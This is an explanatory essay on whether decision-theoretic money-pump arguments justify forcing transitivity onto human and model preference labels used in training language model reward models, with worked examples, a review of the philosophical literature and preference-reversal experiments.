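# Whether money-pump arguments justify imposing transitivity on preference labels

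## What are preference labels, and what does it mean to impose transitivity on them?

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one of two items is better than the other. In language model training, the items are usually two responses to the same prompt, and developers use large collections of these labels to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers the way people want. Many methods for doing this assume or enforce that the labels are transitive, meaning that if they rank response A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. One defence of transitivity is the money-pump argument from decision theory, which holds that a trader can get anyone with circular preferences to pay for a series of trades that leaves them with what they started with. Whether this argument carries over from trades to training data depends largely on where the data come from.

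### From a comparison to an assistant

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response proposes an apology, a reason and a new date. The other amounts to saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. A labeller picks the first. The dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, but often not the reason for the choice.

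Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked out much of the method for using such entries. They sampled several summaries of each of many Reddit posts, showed people two at a time, and collected 64,832 comparisons. They then built a reward model by taking a language model that could already summarise and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the score for a given post and summary. Training adjusted the reward model until preferred summaries tended to score higher than rejected ones. The summariser then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifted the summariser towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

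People never see most of the text that the summariser produces in that last step. The reward model scores it in their place, so any structure it imposes on their judgments also affects the summariser. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, but it still assigns one number to each response. In Zeng and colleagues' derivation, that number is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of producing the response and the starting model's.

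Developers now need fewer preference labels for mathematics and code, because a program can often check the answer. They still depend on somebody's judgment for questions such as whether a story is engaging, which no program can check.

### Who gives the labels

The labeller may be a crowdworker, a specialist or another language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually careful human labelling effort at the chipmaker Nvidia, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software to judge code. Three to five people independently compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale, which ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team averaged the three closest judgments, or discarded the pair if even those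 differed too much. Each label in this dataset therefore combines several people's opinions, and pairs whose average rounds to a tie are not used to train reward models.

Language models can label pairs at a scale that no group of people could match. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million pairs. People labelled a "gold" portion, and language models labelled a "silver" portion using the human examples as a guide. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the open model Olmo 3 learned partly from 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged.

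Preference labels are not ground truth in the way an answer key is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, on which two reasonable annotators may differ. On a sample of summary comparisons, labellers agreed with Stiennon and colleagues 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

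### Asymmetry, completeness, transitivity

Write "A over B" for the judgment that A is better than B. Then:

- Asymmetry is the rule that A over B and B over A cannot both hold.
- Completeness is the rule that any two items stand in some relation: one is over the other, or they tie.
- Transitivity is the rule that if A is over B and B is over C, then A is over C.
- A cycle is a set of comparisons that leads back to its start, such as A over B, B over C, C over A.

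Asymmetry is hardly an assumption, because "better" is a comparative, like "taller" or "later", and calling A better than B means calling B worse than A. Someone who says both that A is better than B and that B is better than A, by the same standard and at the same time, has misspoken or lost track of the question.

Checking for asymmetry takes only two items, shown in both orders. Language models often fail this check because many of them favour a response for its position. Yet a labeller that does badly on asymmetry can still look nearly perfect on transitivity. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested both properties on summaries. Mistral-7B, a small model that is now several generations old, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 59.9% of pairs, but 95.1% of the sets of five summaries contained no cycles.

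A relation can also be asymmetric without being transitive. Transitivity involves a third item, so no single pair can settle it. In rock-paper-scissors, "beats" is asymmetric (rock beats scissors, scissors never beat rock) but forms a cycle. "Better" may differ from "beats" in this respect, but showing that takes a separate argument, which the grammar of the comparative does not obviously supply. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers instead of one and computes a score for each pair from the two lists. Swapping the responses always flips the score's sign, so asymmetry holds exactly, but cycles remain possible. The model learned cyclic preferences with near-perfect accuracy.

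Given asymmetry, a cycle violates transitivity, because A over B and B over C would require A over C, and the cycle contains C over A. A violation of transitivity guarantees a cycle only if every pair has been compared and there are no ties. If the labels put A over B and B over C but nobody has compared A with C, there is no cycle, and nobody can tell from the labels whether the labeller is transitive. Random labels also often look transitive when there are few items. Leaving out ties, three items allow eight possible sets of answers, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so a labeller who flipped a coin for every pair would look transitive three times out of four. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets are rankings, so the chance falls to about 12%.

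Many datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, include only two responses to each prompt, so they cannot contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt. Developers impose transitivity later, through the model they fit to the data.

### Why a single score cannot reproduce a cycle

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, still describe as the standard. It gives each response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

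P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring option a 70% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

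Any model that gives each response one number and favours the response with the higher number rules out cycles, whatever formula it uses to turn scores into probabilities. If rA is greater than rB, and rB is greater than rC, then rA must be greater than rC, whereas a cycle would require rC to be greater than rA.

The Bradley-Terry model requires an even stronger condition. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), it fits the comparisons exactly if and only if their log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses) sum to zero around every closed loop. So in the model, the comparisons of A with B and B with C determine both the direction and the strength of the preference between A and C.

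### Three summaries of one article

Suppose labellers compare three summaries of a news article, A, B and C, and judge each pair equally often. They prefer A to B in 70% of labels, B to C in 70%, and C to A in 60%. Some labels go against the majority on every pair, so "A over B" here describes the majority preference, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

Scores that matched the first two figures would predict A over C in about 84% of labels, but the actual share is 40%. Since no scores can match all three figures, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score and C the lowest, and predicts 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C. It reduces two clear majorities to near ties and predicts a majority for A over C when the actual majority is for C.

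Labellers can produce these percentages even if each of them has transitive preferences. Suppose that 40 out of a hundred labellers rank the summaries A > B > C, 30 rank them B > C > A, and 30 rank them C > A > B. Then 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Zeng and colleagues give a symmetrical example, in which three people have three different rankings and each preference in the cycle has a two-thirds majority. The same percentages could also come from a single language model whose answers vary from run to run. Unless the dataset records who gave each label, it looks the same whether the labels came from the hundred labellers or the one model.

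### Four ways of imposing transitivity

To impose transitivity is to handle the labels so that no cycle remains in what the assistant learns from. Developers can do this in four ways:

1. They can fit a scalar model such as Bradley-Terry, which leaves the labels as they are and cannot reproduce the cycle.
2. They can delete labels that form cycles, until the rest are compatible with some ranking.
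3. They can estimate a ranking from all the labels and replace the labels with the ones that the ranking implies, as Liu and colleagues in *Aligning with Logic* do by sorting items on their wins minus their losses.
4. They can ask for some comparisons and infer the others, as Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do with clips of simulated robots, slotting each new clip into a sorted list after a handful of questions.

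In the running example, the first three methods give much the same result. The scalar model puts A over C, as above. Someone deleting labels would probably start with the comparison of A and C, which has the weakest majority, and the only ranking that agrees with the remaining majorities puts A over C. Sorting by wins and losses also gives A, B, C, since A wins 55% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 45%. The replacement labels then put A over C every time, including the 60% of cases in which the labeller chose C.

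Inference is less predictable, because the result depends on which pairs are compared first. Suppose each pair is labelled by majority vote. If labellers compare A with B and B with C, the inferred label is A over C, even though 60% of them would have chosen C. If they instead compare C with A and A with B, the inferred label is C over B, even though 70% would have chosen B. Choi and colleagues state that they assume transitivity, and acknowledge that it may not always hold in practice.

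Some pipelines cannot produce cycles. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and every pair in a ranking became training data. Ranking nine responses yields 36 labels, all consistent because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) collected no human labels. It used a judge model to score four responses to each prompt, ranked them on a composite of those scores and a few other measures, and then drew pairs from the ranking. Datasets like these are transitive by construction, so they are poor evidence about whether the same labellers would have produced cycles if asked about one pair at a time.

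The majority preferences among the three summaries form a cycle. Anyone who kept offering swaps for a small fee could exploit an agent that held these preferences and traded on them. Is that a reason to remove the cycle from the data?

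## How does a money pump show that cyclic preferences are irrational?

An agent owns A and has $100. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader who owns B and C makes it three offers:

1. C in exchange for A. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. B in exchange for C. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts.
3. A in exchange for B and one dollar. The agent prefers A to B by enough to pay a dollar for the difference, so it accepts.

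The agent now has A and $99. Nobody lied to it or forced it to trade, and at every step it got something it preferred to what it had. If its preferences stay the same as its money runs down, the trader can repeat the offers until the agent has A and nothing else.

The money-pump argument assumes that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to this kind of exploitation, and that being open to it is a sign of irrationality. Philosophers have disputed both claims.

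### Mr. S. and the three professorships

The example goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). A department head offers a Mr. S. three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. would rather be a full professor than an associate, and an associate than an assistant, because each time the extra prestige is worth more to him than $500. But he would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in prestige.

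Each of these judgments looks sensible by itself, and there are other reasonable ways to arrive at a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the fullest current defence of the argument, Gustafsson (2022) mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whatever the majority prefers. Such a person could end up with the cycle among the three news summaries.

Davidson and colleagues' main argument against Mr. S. is that he cannot make a rational choice. They propose that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. This argument involves no trading. They then add the bribes, an idea they credit to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head lets Mr. S. move from assistant to associate professor for a small payment, and from associate to full professor for another $25. As Mr. S. leaves satisfied, the department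 head calls him back and points out that he would rather be an assistant professor.

Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free. The point may only have been that Mr. S. would regret any choice among the three jobs. In that case, the bribes illustrate an inconsistency that exists without them. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, rejects the attempt to do without a sequence of choices and argues that cyclical choice can only occur over time.

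Davidson and colleagues recognized a difficulty with this argument. Mr. S. makes his choices one after another, so each could come from a rational ranking that he holds only at that moment. They therefore prefer to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for a while, and a choice as evidence of it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices, they would reconsider calling him irrational.

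### Why the agent is willing to pay

The third trade happens only if the agent is willing to give something up for A. An agent that refused to pay for anything could keep its cyclic preferences without losing money.

Gustafsson deals with this by introducing a "souring", a copy of an option that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. For example, A− is A with a dollar less, though the loss can be in anything the agent values. If the agent strictly prefers A to B, Gustafsson argues, it must prefer A by some margin, so it must still prefer some souring of A, perhaps a very slight one, to B. If even the smallest coin is more than the margin, the trader can ask for a small chance of a coin. The agent then pays only with some probability, but the trader still risks nothing.

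With the soured option A− included, the agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to A. It presumably also prefers C to A−, since A− is a worse version of A.

### An agent that sees the whole sequence

An agent can avoid the loss by noticing where the trades are heading and stopping. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, and Gustafsson accepts that it defeats the standard pump. Gustafsson also holds that a pump proves little if the trader knows more than the agent, because losing money to a better-informed trader need not be irrational. A convincing pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

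Such an agent can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and taking that into account when it considers the earlier ones. In the standard pump, the reasoning goes as follows:

- At the third offer it would hold B, and it would pay to swap B for A−.
- At the second offer it would hold C. Accepting B would therefore lead to A−, and refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
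- At the first offer, accepting C therefore means ending up with C. It prefers C to A, so it accepts.

The agent makes one free trade, keeps C and pays nothing.

The philosopher Edward McClennen concluded in 1990 that money pumps work only on short-sighted agents. Rabinowicz argued the same in 1995, but in autumn 1997 he found a pump that works on an agent with foresight, which he published in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). In this version, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers.

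Repeating the offers changes the agent's reasoning. If it holds C and refuses B at the second offer, it will get the same offer again at the third and accept, because no offers follow. Refusing at the second offer therefore leads to B, while accepting leads to A−, which the agent prefers. If it refuses the first trade, it will end up with B, by similar reasoning. Its first decision is therefore between A− and B. It accepts, and ends up paying to go from A to A−, even though it foresaw every step.

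This result relies on the doubtful assumption that the agent expects to choose rationally later, even after choosing irrationally. Someone who has just made a foolish choice may reasonably expect to make another. If the agent expects particular mistakes of this kind, its best first move is to refuse, and the pump fails.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed the problem with a design in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The agent holds A throughout and knows that it will get at most three offers:

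| Offer | If it accepts, it gets | If it refuses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | It gets offer 2 | Accept, because refusing would lead to B |
| 2 | B | It gets offer 3 | Accept, because refusing would lead to C |
| 3 | C | It keeps A | Accept, because it prefers C to A |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom up. At the third offer, the agent would take C. At the second, its choice would therefore be between B and C, and it would take B. At the first, its choice is between A− and B, so it takes A−. It therefore pays the trader a dollar to end the offers, although it could have kept A without paying by refusing all three.

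This "upfront" pump doesn't assume that the agent would trust itself to choose rationally after a mistake, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. It would still be rational there, so it would take C. At the second offer it would foresee this, so refusing B would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose it could reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally. It would take B there. At the first offer it would foresee this, so refusing A− would be irrational, which again contradicts the supposition. A rational agent with these preferences therefore accepts A− and pays.

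The design works for a cycle of any length, with one more offer for each extra option. Gustafsson also extends it so that the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the start, provided that adding the same small sum to every option does not change the agent's preferences. But any payment, however small, for something the agent could have kept for free is enough for the argument.

Gustafsson agrees that paying the dollar may look sensible, given what the agent expects of itself, but places the fault in the preferences. The only reason the agent cannot count on keeping A is that its own cyclic preferences would lead it to give A up later. Gustafsson also assumes that being rational should not depend on which situations one happens to face. One possible situation in which the preferences force an irrational payment is therefore enough to show that the preferences are irrational, even if few agents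 will ever meet such a trader. The argument does not imply that cyclic preferences will cost anyone money in practice.

Arif Ahmed proposed a subtler way to escape the pump in 2017. His rule tells the agent to avoid, whenever it can, any option that could lead to an outcome it would not have picked from the full menu. The agent would never pick A− from a menu that includes A, so it refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still applies to this agent, and adds a pump in which the rule does not protect it.

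In that pump, the agent holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. The trader first offers to let the agent keep the ticket and face no further trades for one dollar. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then offers whatever the agent prefers to its prize, for two dollars: C for A, A for B or B for C. If each preference is strong enough to outweigh two dollars, the agent will accept whichever swap it is offered. Refusing the opening offer therefore leaves the agent with equal chances of A, B and C, minus two dollars, while accepting it leaves the same chances minus one dollar. Ahmed's rule cannot exclude both options, and the agent prefers the smaller loss, so it pays the dollar.

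### Violations of transitivity that are not cycles

The pumps so far work against cycles of strict preference. An agent's preferences can fail to be transitive in other ways:

- It prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C.
- It prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A.
- It ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, but cannot compare A with C.

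Gustafsson illustrates the pattern with two ties using cups of coffee. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee, cares only about the taste, and cannot tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three. This person is indifferent between one and two lumps and between two and three, but prefers three to one. No strict preferences form a cycle, but "at least as good as" is not transitive, because one lump is at least as good as two, and two are at least as good as three, but one is not at least as good as three. According to *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012), psychologists have found a lot of evidence for this pattern and often explain it by thresholds of perception.

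The upfront pump does not work on this coffee drinker. Let A be three lumps of sugar, B one lump and C two. At the last offer, the drinker might take C or keep A, and is happy either way. The drinker finds C at least as good as B, and A better than B, so refuses B at the second offer. Foreseeing this, the drinker has no reason to pay at the first offer.

One repair uses a small fee to break the ties. If an agent is indifferent between A and C, it should prefer C to A−, which is A minus the fee. If it also prefers A to B and B to C, it then prefers A− to B, B to C, and C to A−. The upfront pump can exploit this cycle.

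But the step from "A ties with C" to "C is better than A−" is a special case of transitivity, which the argument is supposed to establish. Some ties also seem to remain when one option carries a small fee. A person may be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar, while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar. Gustafsson responds that such ties behave like pairs the agent cannot compare, and builds a separate pump for those.

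That pump needs more premises. One is that an agent should avoid a course of action that might leave it worse off by a definite amount and could not leave it better off. The pump also requires distinguishing options that an agent cannot rank when it compares them from options that it has not yet compared. Only the options it cannot rank count as a gap in its preferences. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity depends on ruling out such gaps, but the argument against loops that combine ties with at least one strict preference does not.

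### Turning ties into a cycle with a die

In a 2010 article, *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences*, Gustafsson found a way to avoid assuming a piece of transitivity. The idea is to replace the options with lotteries over them. Here are three tickets for the coffee drinker, each of which pays out according to the roll of a die:

| Ticket | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
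| X | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Y | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Z | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, ticket X gives three lumps and ticket Y gives one, so X is better. On any other roll the two cups differ by a single lump, and the drinker is indifferent. X is never worse and is sometimes better, so the drinker should prefer X to Y. By the same reasoning, the drinker should prefer Y to Z, because Y is better on a 5 or 6, and Z to X, because Z is better on a 3 or 4. These preferences among the tickets form a cycle that a trader can exploit, even though the drinker's preferences among the cups had no cycle.

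The only new premise is a dominance principle: a rational agent prefers one lottery to another if the first is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event that has a chance of happening. People who think ties like the coffee drinker's are reasonable can accept this principle without giving up their examples, so it does not beg the question against them.

Mongin raises two problems with applying the dominance principle, without challenging the principle itself. The milder one is that the argument depends on what the agent believes about the die, even if a philosopher says that it is fair. An agent who is certain that the die will never show 1 or 2 has no reason to prefer X to Y, so the cycle breaks. This may not trouble Gustafsson much, since on the later standard one possible situation is enough, and the same coffee drinker could face a die they believe is fair.

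Mongin's more serious problem is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. For example, a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for a climb a year ahead. The climber would find all three equally dull in excellent condition and equally horrendous in poor condition. The climber would have the coffee drinker's pattern only in fair condition, preferring Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso and being indifferent between each of them and Monte Rosa. If the climber's condition determines the outcome of each lottery, the climber has only one strict preference among the lotteries, and a cycle needs three.

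Mongin argues that using a die instead does not solve the problem, because the climber still doesn't know what condition they will be in. Each result of the die is compatible with all three conditions, so the climber has no single set of preferences to apply to it. Mongin concludes that the extended argument is "by no means invalid" but "restricted in scope".

This objection has less force against Gustafsson's 2022 book, which defines an outcome as a description of everything the agent cares about. On that definition, climbing Mont Blanc in fair condition and climbing it in poor condition are different outcomes, and the dominance principle applies to them separately. But the argument then requires lotteries over outcomes described in that much detail. Overall, the case against strict cycles requires fewer premises than the case against every failure of transitivity.

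### Sticking to a plan

McClennen thought that an agent with cyclic preferences could protect itself by being resolute. Before the first offer of the upfront pump, the agent plans to refuse every offer, and it then does so, even though it would otherwise have taken C at the third offer. It keeps A and pays nothing. In this proposal, according to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent can defend the plan both when making it and when acting on it.

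Resoluteness does stop the trader. What remains in dispute is whether it clears the preferences of the charge of irrationality, and Gustafsson presses the point by asking what happens at the third offer. There are several possibilities:

- The agent still prefers C, all things considered, and keeps A anyway. Then it is choosing against its own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational.
- Adopting the plan has changed its preferences, so that it now prefers A to C. Then it has escaped by giving up the cycle. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
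- The plan has made it unable to accept, as the ropes did for Odysseus. Then it had an extra option that was not part of the original problem, and the trader can design a case in which that option costs too much.

Gustafsson takes the same view of the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely. If they stop by revising their preferences, they have learned the lesson of the argument.

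This dispute rests on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on earlier parts of the sequence. Someone who thinks that having made a plan is itself a reason to follow it will reject this principle, and with it the claim that a rational agent takes C at the third offer. Gustafsson replies that merely having adopted a plan gives the agent no reason to stick to it once the agent would rather do something else.

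Rabinowicz, who invented the first pump that can exploit an agent with foresight, takes a position between the two. *Money Pump with Foresight* grants that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because the rationality of an action is a local matter. It also accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable, but questions whether exploitability proves irrationality at all.

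### Remembering past trades

An agent might also care about its history. In the standard pump, it could prefer A− to B in general but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A for free". It would then refuse the last trade because it remembers giving A away.

Gustafsson objects that if every difference in history creates a new option, nothing an agent does could show a violation of transitivity, because any cycle could be removed by describing the options more finely. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

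Some preferences only appear to be cyclic. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. This is because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, and the preferences are transitive.

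Gustafsson argues that having once been able to keep A is not a difference of this kind. By the last trade, that chance is gone, so it is a sunk cost, which a rational agent ignores. Even at the start of the upfront pump, the agent can foresee that it will not keep A, so it should already treat A as lost.

This reply requires more than consistency because it restricts what the agent may care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that it departs from a purely formal theory. A LessWrong post, *a confusion about preference orderings*, also treats the claim that past trades do not affect what the agent now wants as a substantive assumption. Davidson and colleagues had themselves used redescription to defend transitivity, suggesting that if someone's valuation of x changes over time, x at the earlier time and x at the later time are different alternatives. Anyone who uses redescription to defend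 transitivity against counterexamples needs a reason for not allowing it to defend cyclic preferences against money pumps, and Gustafsson's restriction is an attempt to provide one.

### What the argument assumes

The argument against cycles needs all of the following:

1. **One agent.** The same agent holds all the preferences and makes all the choices. Two people with different preferences can each choose rationally and still end up with a result that both like less than another they could have reached together, as in the prisoner's dilemma.
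2. **Preferences held at the same time.** The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A throughout. If it changes its mind between trades, it may simply be paying for what it now wants.
3. **Preferences that govern choice.** At each offer the agent takes whichever of the remaining outcomes it prefers, regardless of earlier plans and losses.
4. **Options that the agent can hold and exchange.** It must be possible for the agent to have A and to swap it for B or C, and there must be a slightly worse version of A. Nobody can choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome", so no trader can exploit a preference between them.
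5. **A sequence of offers.** The agent knows the sequence in advance and is free to refuse every offer. The sequence has to be possible but need not be likely.
6. **A loss by the agent's own lights.** The agent ends up with something it likes less than what it could have kept. If it does not care about money, there is nothing irrational about giving money away.

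## Does the argument reach the people or models that give the labels?

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue that developers should build transitivity into the way they collect preferences. They contrast empirical alignment, which fits an AI system to the behaviour that researchers observe in people, with prescriptive alignment, which starts from rules that people have agreed on in advance. They favour the prescriptive kind, and transitivity is their main example of such a rule. Their reasoning goes like this:

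1. Money-pump arguments give transitivity strong theoretical support.
2. People accept transitivity as a rule of rational choice, but experiments often find them breaking it, particularly when the situation is dynamic and there are many options.
3. They break it out of "limited comprehension" and not because they have decided against it.
4. A system that learned from their raw choices would copy their confusion instead of serving their interests. Whoever collects the preferences should therefore infer any comparison that earlier answers already settle.

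This case rests on two claims, that a trader could get people with cyclic preferences to pay for nothing and that people themselves want their preferences to be transitive. Someone might want to be consistent without worrying about traders, or be open to exploitation and not mind. Rodemann and colleagues give money pumps only half a sentence, and they do not ask whether a labeller resembles the agent in the argument.

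### A labeller has nothing to trade

Suppose a crowdworker compares three summaries and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The worker doesn't own any of the summaries, so they have nothing to trade. They also don't know which pair will come next, and they earn the same whichever summary they pick. Three assumptions of the money pump therefore fail: options the agent can hold and exchange, a known sequence of offers, and a loss by the agent's own standards.

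This objection is weaker than it seems. Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible situation, and it is easy to imagine one here. Suppose we give the worker summary A to keep and then offer the swaps. The souring could be a copy of summary A with a spelling mistake, if the worker minds spelling mistakes. A worker who really had cyclic preferences and acted on them would end up with the misspelt copy when they could have kept the clean one.

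The other three assumptions are harder to satisfy by imagining a situation, because they concern the preferences themselves. The labels have to come from one agent, who holds all the preferences at the same time and would act on them. If no such agent exists, we have nobody to put in the imagined situation.

Each of the hundred labellers has a ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle. We can give each labeller summary A and then offer the three trades from the standard pump: give up A to get C, then C to get B, then B and a dollar to get A.

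| Labellers | Ranking | What they do | What they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A > B > C | Refuse C | A, for free |
| 30 | B > C > A | Accept C, accept B, refuse to pay for A | B, for free |
| 30 | C > A > B | Accept C, refuse B | C, for free |

The trader makes no money, and every labeller ends up with their favourite summary.

The result changes if the hundred act as a committee that owns one summary and votes on each offer. Sixty vote to swap A for C, and 70 vote to swap C for B. Then 70 vote to return to A, and the committee pays the dollar if the charge doesn't change anyone's vote. So a developer who committed to trading on majority labels could lose money, but that wouldn't show a fault in any labeller's preferences. Whether pooled labels should form a ranking is a separate question about how to combine people's opinions.

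Gustafsson's reply to one critic shows why the argument doesn't extend to a pool of labellers. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended agents who lose money over a series of choices by comparing them to rational players in a prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson answers that the dilemma depends on the players having different preferences. The victim of a money pump has the same preferences at every step and knows what it chose earlier, so it should be able to coordinate with itself. Labellers who have never met and who disagree about the summaries are like the players in that dilemma.

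Even when one person gives all three labels, their preferences may change between comparisons. A worker may compare A with B on Monday and C with A on Thursday, after reading two hundred other summaries. Rodemann and colleagues themselves criticise the assumption that people's preferences about model answers stay the same, and suggest that earlier answers may serve as anchors for later judgments. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in revising a preference. A cycle in labels collected over a week may therefore reflect a change of mind, which a money-pump argument does not show to be irrational.

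A label also does not always show which option the labeller would take. If the guidelines tell workers to favour the more complete of two summaries, a worker who prefers short ones will still mark the longer one as better, even though they would choose the shorter one to keep.

### When a label reveals a choice

The best defence of the claim that labellers can be exploited is that labels reveal dispositions. The worker makes no trades when labelling, but someone who picks A over B when asked would usually also take A over B if both were on offer. Davidson and colleagues treated choices similarly, as evidence of a preference that lasts for a while. If three labels form a cycle and reveal three such dispositions in one person, that person has cyclic preferences, and the money-pump argument applies even if no one ever offers the trades.

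The money-pump argument is convincing in some cases. Suppose the student who has to email a professor about a late assignment asks an assistant for three drafts and compares them two at a time, intending to send the winner. One person makes all the comparisons within a few minutes, for one purpose, and bears the consequences. If the student prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, a writing app that charged for restoring an earlier draft could take them from A to C, from C to B, and then back to A for a fee. The argument gives the student a good reason to reconsider those preferences.

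The money-pump argument is much less convincing for a paid annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's email. The annotator won't send either reply and has no stake in how the professor reacts. To predict from the labels what the annotator would do with something at stake, we have to assume that people answer the same way when nothing depends on the answer. Experiments on preference reversal give reasons to doubt this.

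### What happened when experimenters ran the pump

In May 1968 the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a college student about two bets, in a recording that Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* presents. The transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives the details:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | The student's three bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 | 500, 650, 550 |
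| Safe bet | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 | 400, 400, 400 |

Both bets are worth about 385 points on average. The student chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but bid more for the long shot each time. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

If he would buy and sell at the prices in his last bids, a trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, give him the safe bet in exchange for it, and then buy the safe bet back for 400. He would again have no bet, but 150 fewer points.

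People often choose a safe bet over a long shot but set a higher selling price for the long shot. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) reports that, in the first published experiments, 42.5% of responses followed this pattern when the winnings were imaginary and 32.1% did when they were real. The opposite inconsistency appeared in fewer than 5% of responses in both cases. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit these findings but confirmed them. In their experiment, 56% of choices of the safe bet conflicted with the prices among subjects who received a fixed payment, and 70% did among those who played for real money.

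A preference reversal compares a choice with a price, so it differs slightly from three pairwise labels that form a cycle. Intransitive preferences could explain a reversal, but so could a failure of what Braga calls procedure invariance, where people evaluate the same bet differently depending on how they are asked. If changing the question can reverse someone's ranking of two bets, a label is uncertain evidence of what the labeller would accept in a trade.

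Having something at stake also seems to change how people answer. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, a study of noisy choice, found that stable preferences combined with random errors could not explain the answers when the gambles were hypothetical, but could when the experimenters played the gambles out, even without paying anyone. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined existing data in *Preference Reversals* and found that the same explanation fitted well when subjects had a financial reason to report their true preferences. Most labellers are closer to the hypothetical condition, because they never use the responses they judge.

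Experimenters have also exploited inconsistent subjects in practice. *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) was an early paper to study the two topics together. Braga notes that it counted all inconsistencies as one total. This makes the study less useful for telling systematic reversals from carelessness, because random slips should produce reversals in both directions.

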